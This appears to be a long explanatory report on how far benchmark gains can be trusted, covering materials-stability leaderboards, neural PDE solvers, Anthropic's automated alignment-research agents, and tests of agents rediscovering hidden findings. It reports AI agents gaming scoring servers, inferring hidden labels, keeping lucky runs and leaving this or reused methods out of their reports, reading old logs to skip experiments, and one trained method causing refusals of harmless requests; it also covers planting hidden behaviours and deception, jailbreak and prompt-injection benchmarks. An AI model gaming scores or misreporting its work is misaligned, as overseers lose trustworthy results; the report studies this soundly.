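Riebesell and colleagues compared the network CGCNN with CGCNN+P, a version trained on additional, slightly distorted crystals. The extra crystals cut the average error from 0.138 to 0.113 eV per atom. But only 39.2% of the crystals that CGCNN+P labelled stable were stable, compared with 43.6% for CGCNN. More of CGCNN+P's predictions lay close to the stability threshold of zero, where a small error can change whether a crystal is labelled stable.

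CGCNN+P did find more of the stable crystals, 69% compared with 61%, so a laboratory that worries more about missing a material than about wasted tests might still prefer it. Average error is a poor measure of how well a model finds stable materials or avoids wasted tests. Predicting the same average value for every crystal gives an error of 0.124, lower than CGCNN's, but is useless for choosing materials. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) found that models given only a compound's composition wrongly classified 25% to 38% of unstable compounds as stable, and predicted worse results in a real search.

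The leaderboard now ranks models by a combined score, with 50% from the F1 score for stability, 40% from predictions of how well crystals conduct heat, and 10% from the accuracy of the relaxed structures. These were some of the standings in November 2026, where precision is the share of "stable" predictions that were right.

| Rank | Model | Combined score | F1 | Precision | Average error (eV per atom) | Crystals in training data |
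|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 0.913 | 0.935 | 93.1% | 0.017 | 6.6 million |
| 2 | Prophet-OAME-MBD | 0.912 | 0.928 | 92.7% | 0.018 | 16.4 million |
| 3 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM | 0.910 | 0.933 | 94.2% | 0.017 | 6.6 million |
| 8 | PET-OAM-XL | 0.898 | 0.924 | 92.9% | 0.019 | 6.6 million |
| 11 | eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.888 | 0.925 | 92.8% | 0.018 | 6.6 million |
| 24 | eSEN-30M-MP | 0.797 | 0.831 | 80.4% | 0.033 | 146,000 |
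| 42 | eqV2 M | 0.558 | 0.917 | 92.4% | 0.020 | 3.4 million |

EPFL took first place in February with PET-OAM-XL. The two eSEN entries are almost the same size and differ mainly in their training data, a difference that raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.925. Riebesell and colleagues deliberately allow such differences because they want to find the most useful model rather than the cleverest design. eqV2 M predicts stability nearly as well as the leading models but ranks 42nd because it does badly on heat conduction.

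With more than 200,000 test crystals, sampling error is small, and the limit is now the accuracy of density functional theory (DFT). The leading models' average error of 0.017 eV per atom is about half the typical gap between DFT and experiment for compounds that compete only with other compounds. A further improvement of 0.001 eV per atom would show closer agreement with DFT but almost nothing about real crystals.

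### Weak baselines in fluid simulation

Engineers simulate air and water by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as velocity change in space and time. Many papers claim that neural networks solve these equations much faster than conventional solvers. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver on fluid-related equations. It found that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

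They set two rules for a fair comparison. The methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be an efficient one for that problem. Many papers broke the first rule by comparing a rough neural solution with a highly accurate conventional one. A conventional solver can also run many times faster when it only has to give a rough answer, so such a comparison doesn't show that the neural method is faster.

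McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver won seven. In one case, the neural solver went from 24 times faster than the baseline to 10 times slower. In another, its advantage fell from 1,000 times to 7 times.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out bad results. Of the 76 papers claiming an advantage, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. They compared these with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a method known to be slower than conventional solvers on such problems. Only 8% of those abstracts mentioned relative speed.

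Later comparisons have given mixed results. A group at the Technical University of Munich admitted that it had left out a comparison at matched accuracy from its work on airflow around wings. When it added one, its network was still 9.5 times faster on an ordinary processor. In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?* (2026), the best of 16 neural solvers had an error of 0.316 after 80 steps, while a conventional simulation on a coarse grid had an error of 0.010. That comparison covers only accuracy. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (2025) also found much lower errors with a conventional method on simple equations.

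A fast network must also repay the cost of its training. In *Breakeven complexity*, Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) calculate how many times someone must use it before it saves any time:

$$N^* = \frac{B}{C_{\text{classical}} - C_{\text{network}}}.$$

Here $B$ is the computing time needed to generate the training data and train the network, and the two values of $C$ are the computing times for one solution at equal accuracy. Suppose that $B$ is 1,000 seconds and the network takes 0.01 seconds per solution. A highly accurate conventional solver might take 10 seconds, so the developers could advertise a 1,000-fold speed-up. But if a conventional solver can match the network's accuracy in 0.02 seconds, the network is only twice as fast, and it must be used 100,000 times to make up for the time spent on data and training.

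Zhang and colleagues found that networks needed hundreds of thousands of uses to break even on some of their simpler test problems. The number fell as the problems became harder, for example with more dimensions or more turbulent flow. Networks may therefore help least on the easy problems that researchers often choose for demonstrations.

*Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recalculates the speed-up in a well-known paper on the Fourier neural operator, a popular type of network for solving these equations. The network was 440 times faster per solution, but about 1.5 times faster for the whole job. Huang, Wang and colleagues also show that results can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. The Fourier neural operator beat a rival network, U-Net, on every task in one benchmark collection, 43% of tasks in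 a second and 20% in a third.

Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, did not count the computation used for training, which favours the neural networks, but they chose a suitable conventional solver for each of three problems. On all three, the networks were substantially faster at low to moderate accuracy, but the conventional solvers did better at high accuracy.

### What a well-controlled gain establishes

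A well-controlled gain shows that a particular change improved a particular score by roughly the stated amount under the conditions tested. Sometimes those conditions match the ones in which the result will be used. For example, an engineer who needs a million rough solutions to one of Huang and Stuart's problems can use their result almost as it stands.

Fable's 7.6% gain is also well supported. The testers knew the starting point, removed the timing tricks and repeated the measurement 200 times, so they can be confident that Fable's program trains that network faster on that processor. To attribute the gain to progressive resizing, they would need to remove only the resizing and measure how much of the gain disappears, a procedure called *ablation*.

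Evidence that an idea works beyond the benchmark has to come from other tests. There is some evidence for progressive resizing, which researchers had already used to speed up training on larger image datasets. Researchers who use AI agents to raise an alignment score need similar evidence that the method also works on a production model.

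## Do gains on an alignment metric carry over to a production model?

Some gains carry over to new tests and to somewhat larger models, but it is still unclear whether they carry over to a production model, one that a company trains at full scale and offers to customers. In April 2026, Anthropic reported applying a training method that had worked well on small models to its production model Claude Sonnet 4. The gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

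Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic has published two studies of "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that propose training methods, test them and build on whatever raises a score. Both studies also tested whether some of the gains extended beyond the score the agents were trying to raise.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

People who supervise an AI model need to tell good answers from bad ones, which will become difficult if models surpass them. Researchers can't yet experiment on such models, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a substitute experiment in which a small model supervises a larger one.

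1. Researchers train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers.
2. The teacher labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it as

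$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student no better than its teacher scores 0. Luck affects the PGR more when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. One lucky percentage point adds 0.05 here, but it would add 0.2 if the gap were only 5 points.

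A student model can outperform its teacher because it already learned most of the necessary skills in earlier training, and flawed labels may be enough to bring them out. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the teacher and GPT-4 on language tasks, and nearly 80% with a method that reinforces the student's own confident answers. Results were much worse at predicting which chatbot reply people prefer.

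They also give two reasons the substitute may be too easy. Small models may make different mistakes from human supervisors, and a superhuman model might find human mistakes easier to imitate. Today's student models have also been trained on a great deal of human-level work, but a superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman work in its training text.

### Why this problem has a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the April study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, calls the problem "outcome-gradable". The researchers have the correct labels, so a program can compute any method's PGR without judging the idea behind it.

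Most alignment research has no such answer key. Developers can test a model's mathematical ability by giving it mathematics, but they can't safely give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. To find out whether a new model would deceive them if it stood to gain, they can test its honesty or look for signs of deception inside the network. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about situations nobody has tested. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls such questions "fuzzy".

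Even weak-to-strong supervision can be scored only because it is a substitute for humans supervising a model on tasks they can't judge. In the real situation, humans won't have the correct labels, so they won't be able to compute the performance gap recovered (PGR).

### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen and colleagues ran nine agents in parallel, all using Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The teacher and student were small open-weight Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively. Their task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents shared findings and code through a forum. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked and receive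 a PGR each time.

Two researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would mean an accuracy of 64.6%, and 0.97 would mean 79.4%. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The researchers were adapting existing methods, while the agents could combine methods and invent new ones. The agents also had more time, since two people working eight hours a day for a week put in only 112 hours. But $18,000 is a modest price for a result this much better, and the agents' advantage did not depend entirely on the suggested starting points. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents given no starting points soon settled on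 similar ideas but still reached almost three times the researchers' PGR.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents received a score on the test data after every submission and used it to choose what to try next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions. However, the agents never saw the test labels, and the test data included chat examples from collections not used in training.

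### Mathematics and code

Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' ideas from the chat task to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not the methods. Most of the hand-tuned methods scored around 0.2 on these datasets.

The agents' best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other idea reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. That idea relied heavily on the untrained student's judgements, which were much poorer for code than for mathematics. An idea can therefore depend on a condition that goes unnoticed until the idea is tried on a task that lacks it.

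### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

For the production trial, the team chose a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models' chat task. The method has the untrained student judge each pair of replies, using several wordings and both orders, and estimates when the teacher's labels are reliable. It then combines the student's judgments with the teacher's labels to produce corrected labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process.

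Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on examples of this kind. If the student's own opinion gives A only a 20% chance of being better, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37,$$

and the method overrules the teacher. If the student has no clear opinion and gives A a 50% chance, the answer is 70%, which only repeats what the teacher's label already implied.

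Something close to the second case happened at production scale. Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's own training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. Their best version gained 0.5 points on held-out data, which is within the noise. These are evaluation points, so the gain isn't comparable with a PGR. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The team suspects that it asked for these preferences badly, by making the model choose A or B in a single token. Letting the model reason first might have produced clearer preferences, but the team had not tried this.

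Accounts of the trial differ on which method it used. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both say it was the agents' most effective one. The technical account, which is more specific and probably correct, names the method that scored 0.78. If so, the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97.

One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence that such methods can't work at scale. But the failure fits the result on code, where an idea also failed because the student's own judgement was too poor to use. Anthropic concludes that its agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they are given.

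### The shortcuts the agents found

Some of what the agents exploited had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. On the mathematics data, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it could ignore the teacher. On the coding data, agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which models tended to be correct. Some ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result, or inferred a few hidden labels from small changes in the score.

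None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, although they had tried hard to make the data difficult to exploit. When they patched the environment, the agents found new exploits. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around 10 in hundreds of hours. The team ran its main search on the chat data, which had proved the hardest to exploit, and disqualified the entries it caught using exploits.

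Testing on harder questions from the same field did not expose the dataset shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets, as they did with the two ideas from the chat task.

### Ten alignment failures

The second study, from August 2026, applied the approach to faults that existing benchmarks measure. These faults include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). The version on Anthropic's blog is Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

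For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Every method they proposed had about 30 minutes on one processor to train an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The score on each benchmark resembles PGR, but the ceiling is a perfect score:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline}}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the gap closed on three to five benchmarks, which is low if any one benchmark improves little. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero.

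The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best attempt biases the agents' figure upwards, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. It also says that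 the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

### What the second study tested

Chen and colleagues tested transfer more thoroughly than the April study did. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. But some of these benchmarks closely resembled the ones used in the search. For power seeking, the agents worked with one set of text-adventure games, and the test used other games from the same collection.

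They then chose one leading method for each failure and tried it on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. Petri is the cleaner test because nobody had used its ratings to choose these methods.

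The gains depended on searching with several benchmarks at once. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. A repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks used three different benchmarks. Each group of agents improved its own score, but the average change on benchmarks it had not seen was close to zero.

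Even with several benchmarks, the last improvements in benchmark score added little. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from different positions on the agents' leaderboard and ran 100 Petri conversations with each method. Lower ratings indicate safer behavior.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
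| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. Because there were only four methods for each failure, this could mean that further benchmark gains stop mattering, or only that they matter too little for a test this small to detect.

The methods also had side effects that the check on general ability could miss. Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check usually rejected a method only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic's summary says the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's statement that they "largely" preserved capabilities is more accurate.

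In a separate week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt closed more than twice as much of the gap as the best permitted one. The team rejected it only because a separate measure of unnecessary refusals showed that the model had begun refusing harmless requests.

### A second production trial

Chen and colleagues also worked on a production model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. An agent running the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for it. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

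This is a better result than the Sonnet 4 trial, but the agent searched on the production model itself, so no method had to carry over from small models. The agent also used Petri both to guide the search and to measure the result, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The ten failures cover only part of what production training is for, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. This trial shows that an agent can quickly raise an alignment score on a large model, but it is still unknown whether the model would behave better with real users.

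### Does alignment have measures worth climbing?

Wen and colleagues believe that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without overfitting. Jan Leike, one of the team, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that researchers can already measure much of the field, using PGR for weak-to-strong supervision and automated audits for production models, although he calls the audits "very imperfect". He thinks humans need only build an AI researcher that is about as good as they are and trustworthy enough to take over the harder work, and that they could still read and understand what it did.

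Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that good scores would be enough. Every alignment measure is a proxy, and people often misjudge what it implies about a more capable model. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. In most fields later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment research a company might discover one only after releasing a dangerous model.

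They also worry that people will treat the errors in different papers as independent when combining results. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the 20% comes from one assumption that all ten share, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. Papers by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

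Both sides agree that evaluation is the hard part but disagree about how far better measures can solve it. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, adds that turning a vague worry into a precise question still takes human judgement, which he did not expect to change within 18 months. The Anthropic studies support the optimists on faults that people can already recognise, since several benchmarks produced gains that a single one did not. They offer much less support for relying on scores when nobody can check the answers. Even in April, when the researchers had the correct labels and could read the agents' code, the agents surprised them.

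In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, Arcadia Impact, which also runs automated alignment research, describes a case where an uninformative score may have helped. Its agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The first methods they tried already got the top score, so the score couldn't measure any further improvement. The agents made harder tests of their own and used them to find a better method, and they did much the same when the team repeated the run. The team considers this by far the most successful of the three projects it describes. On another project, an AI judge gave noisy scores to a blog post, and the agents repeatedly resubmitted the same text to try to get a higher score.

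## Can AI agents reproduce findings that were hidden from them?

AI agents can reproduce some hidden findings, mostly when the experiment is straightforward. They have done much worse when they had to work out for themselves what to test and what would count as a good answer. Newer models have replaced most of those tested so far.

These tests check the agent instead of a discovery. A new claim can't be checked against a known answer, so examiners set a question whose answer they know and the agent doesn't. How well the agent does suggests how far to trust its findings on other questions. SciResearch-Eval did this by hiding the properties of a heated plate. Examiners can invent the answer, withhold a published one, or use a result too new for the model to have read.

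### Worlds with invented laws

*DiscoveryWorld*, from 2024, is an early simulated world of this kind. It has 24 tasks at three levels of difficulty, and the hardest would challenge a scientist with an advanced degree. The agent has to form hypotheses, run experiments and act on its conclusions. Details of the tasks vary between runs, so the agent has something new to discover each time.

Three automatic scores record whether the agent completed the task, which relevant steps it took and whether its explanation was right. The explanation score is useful because an agent can complete a task by trial and error without learning why its solution worked. Agents at the time struggled with most of the tasks.

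ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five newer worlds, which the British research funder built to test a system it calls Albert. They imitate chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and a system of causes and effects. Each has about five rules, which produce behaviour completely unlike anything on Earth. Albert has between three and six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. Several copies of a language model divide the work:

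1. An "explorer" takes some first measurements.
2. A "theorist" reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, each with an experiment to test it.
3. A "director" picks one, and a "technician" runs the experiment.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the director submits a theory.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. In the other worlds, neither found more than three of the five rules, and those worlds included some rules that no model found. Even so, scores had risen a lot in the six months before the test.

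ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted the correct rules in its best run, with no penalty for wrong ones. This score shows what a model can find in three tries, which is more than a scientist could expect from using it once. If an agent solves a world in 40% of its runs, at least one of three runs will solve it 78% of the time. Only someone who already knows the rules can be sure which run was the best.

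In early runs, when ARIA left old logs or shared folders visible, agents sometimes also tried to read about previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. According to ARIA, this isn't irrational, since old logs are useful evidence, but it spoils the test. ARIA now isolates the runs from one another and keeps the details of the worlds secret so that they don't end up in future models' training data.

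If such a world stays secret, success in it is good evidence that the agent learned from its experiments, because it can't have remembered a law that exists nowhere else. ARIA built the worlds partly to test the common claim that language models can only recombine what they have read. GPT-5.5's result in the chemistry world counts against the strongest version of that claim.

Success in Albert's worlds is much weaker evidence that the agent could discover a law of nature. The worlds are small and fully observable, and their designers supplied suitable instruments. A biologist who studies a disease doesn't know how many causes it has, or whether any existing instrument can detect them. ARIA also worries that models may have an unfair advantage in worlds that other models helped to write. But such a world may also understate an agent's ability. Knowledge of ordinary chemistry saves a chemist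 from many pointless experiments, but it could mislead an agent in a world with different chemistry.

Invented data can also test whether a model recognises that a question has no answer. Bentham and Srikumar (2026), in *InfiniteScienceGym*, point out that published studies are a poor source of such questions because journals favour clear, positive findings. Their program generates folders of realistic research data and questions about them. For example, a question might ask for the median amount of glucose left after fermentation under conditions that no experiment in the folder meets. The best model they tested, GPT-5.4, answered 49.2% of all the questions correctly. Many models gave confident answers when the data were insufficient.

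### Published findings withheld from the agent

FIRE-Bench, from Wang and colleagues, is somewhat less artificial because it takes its 30 main tasks from 2024 and 2025 conference papers about how language models behave. The agent gets the research question and the datasets, but not the original experimental design or conclusion. One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears in a long text. In the original paper, accuracy was highest when the document was at the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle.

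A language model splits the agent's conclusion and the paper's conclusion into separate claims and compares the two sets. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the agent's claims that match the paper) with recall (the share of the paper's claims that the agent found).

| Agent | Model | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 41.9 |
| OpenHands | GPT-5 | 37.9 |
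| OpenHands | o4-mini | 31.9 |

Most of these runs date from August 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Scores also varied widely between runs. On one task, Claude Code's three runs averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

The agents did best when the question largely determined which experiment to run. On the task about the position of a document, the best score was 91.7. They did badly when the experiment needed a careful control. One paper tested whether a patient's race affects a model's medical predictions by removing every sign of race from the clinical notes, then adding a single racial label and comparing the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the label, and two of the four agents scored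 zero.

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), or RCBench, has 40 tasks across ten sciences. In each task, the agent receives raw data and related papers and must write a research report. Experts have turned a paper hidden from the agent into a weighted list of criteria, which a language model, GPT-5.1, uses to mark the report. A score of 50 out of 100 means the report matches the hidden paper, and a higher score is supposed to indicate a discovery beyond it.

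The best of seven agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 21.5, and Codex with GPT-5.4 came second with 18.4. Taking the best agent's score on each task raises the average to only 24.6. All seven scored above 70 on a separate measure of how professional their reports were, so a reader who judged them by presentation would have greatly overrated them.

In one physics task, agents had to estimate how reliably a quantum computer had run a set of random circuits. The most successful agent, OpenClaw, found that reliability falls as circuits get longer, but it left out several of the paper's cross-checks and the model that predicts reliability from the number of operations. It scored 27.45.

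The slightly newer *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) used one model throughout and changed only the system around it. A basic version scored 22.39. A hierarchy of agents raised this to 23.57, and adding memory raised it to 25.45, which is still about half the score for matching the original paper.

### Remembering or guessing the answer

If the hidden finding is public, it may be in the model's training data. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on papers published before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. These are the results for OpenHands with GPT-5.

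| Difficulty | F1 on papers from before the cutoff | F1 on papers from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 44.5 (7 tasks) | 23.1 (6 tasks) |
| Hard | 22.6 (5 tasks) | 31.0 (5 tasks) |

If the model were remembering the papers, it should have done better on the older ones at both levels, and it didn't. But with so few tasks in each group, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. Wang and colleagues say only that they found no strong sign of contamination.

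An agent might also look the paper up. Wang and colleagues inspected the agents' logs and saw no attempts to do this. RCBench gave some of its models tools for searching the web and the scientific literature, where the target papers may be available. The low scores suggest that the tools didn't help much.

A model can even match a finding that it has neither read nor tested. *ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) gave models the topic and research question of each of 45 recent materials papers and asked them to predict the results. The models had no internet access and ran no experiments, but GPT-5.4 still scored about 0.70 out of 1. For a paper on plastics reinforced with plant fibre, it predicted the main relationships correctly but added an optimum level that the paper didn't report.

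The marking was more lenient than FIRE-Bench's because it didn't penalize irrelevant extra claims, so the two scores aren't comparable. The result still raises a problem for any test based on rediscovery. Many findings are roughly what an informed reader would expect, so an agent can state them correctly even after a worthless experiment. To show that the experiments contributed anything, examiners would need to compare the agent's score with the score of a model that only guesses.

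### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), a group led from Princeton University, avoided leaked answers by using unpublished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they call their method a *shadow evaluation*. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then assessed the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

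One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional GPU credit and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers. Before the trial, nine of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

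The papers themselves were poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got 2 and the other got 1, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons:

1. **Poor judgement of what makes a publishable result.** The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One tried a few warning signals inside the table model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could.
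2. **Uncreative responses to criticism.** The agents could ask AI reviewers for comments, and these raised many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
3. **Failure to start again.** The agent working on tables discarded six approaches within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left, but spent them on a paper about its negative result.
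4. **Poor use of time and money.** The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.
5. **Forgotten instructions.** Both papers were longer than the nine pages allowed, so the conference would have rejected them without a review.

A rerun of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems, though Sol mismanaged its budget differently. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, leaving little to test the best one properly.

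The AI reviewers might be useful as automatic checkers for research. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and the human experts agreed. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that some of the team were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These biases could have lowered the marks somewhat, but they don't explain the broken page limits or the unspent budgets. Blind review also has a weakness, because a developer can submit many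 papers and publicise only the one that is accepted.

### A training method the models had not seen

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, ran a test in which the hidden finding was a training method with a measurable benefit. The method, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent an equally good method without having seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. On the test's scale, which works like the performance gap recovered (PGR), 0% means no better than the starting method and 100% means as good as SDPO.

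On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After comparing the methods at similar training times and leaving out gains from luck, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method did not improve performance.

The agents' reports made their results look better than they were. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, and they recognised in their logs that this would inflate their scores. Fable described these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its report mentioned them only briefly, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the supposedly new methods at length without making clear that these methods had little effect or already existed. Human researchers therefore had to check every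 result, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in their trial. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Sol also reported a negative result honestly in its rerun. Sol behaved quite differently in the two tests, possibly because Epoch AI asked for a higher score while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a good paper, but nobody has tested this explanation.

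Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI published its results. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its report didn't mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble implementing the idea as well as finding it.

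### Cost, leakage and unexpected discoveries

| Where the hidden answer comes from | Cost | Risk that the answer leaks | Credit for a valid but unexpected finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented world | Designing the world, then up to a day of computing per run for Albert | Low if the rules stay secret and runs are isolated | Little need, because the designers know the rules |
| A published paper | $2.21 to $12.67 in total model use per agent for FIRE-Bench; expert time for RCBench's criteria | High, and hard to measure | Usually none |
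| An unpublished paper, marked by its authors | $3,000 for model use, processor time and days of expert work | Very low until the paper appears | Yes, if the experts find it convincing |
| A new training method | 3,000 processor-hours per agent, plus checks by researchers | Low until new models train on the paper | Yes, if it raises the chosen score |

The tests with the least leakage also go out of date soonest. The SDPO paper came out in January 2026, and by October some models already knew its method. One of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is now public too, so they will need new questions for future models. A test set in an invented world can stay useful for longer, because its designers never have to publish that world's laws.

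The last column of the table matters most for discovery, since the purpose of an AI scientist is to find things that nobody expected. Marking against a published paper can discourage this. If a paper makes four claims, an agent that reports exactly those four gets an F1 score of 100 on FIRE-Bench. If the agent also reports four other true claims, its precision falls to 50% and its F1 score to 67.

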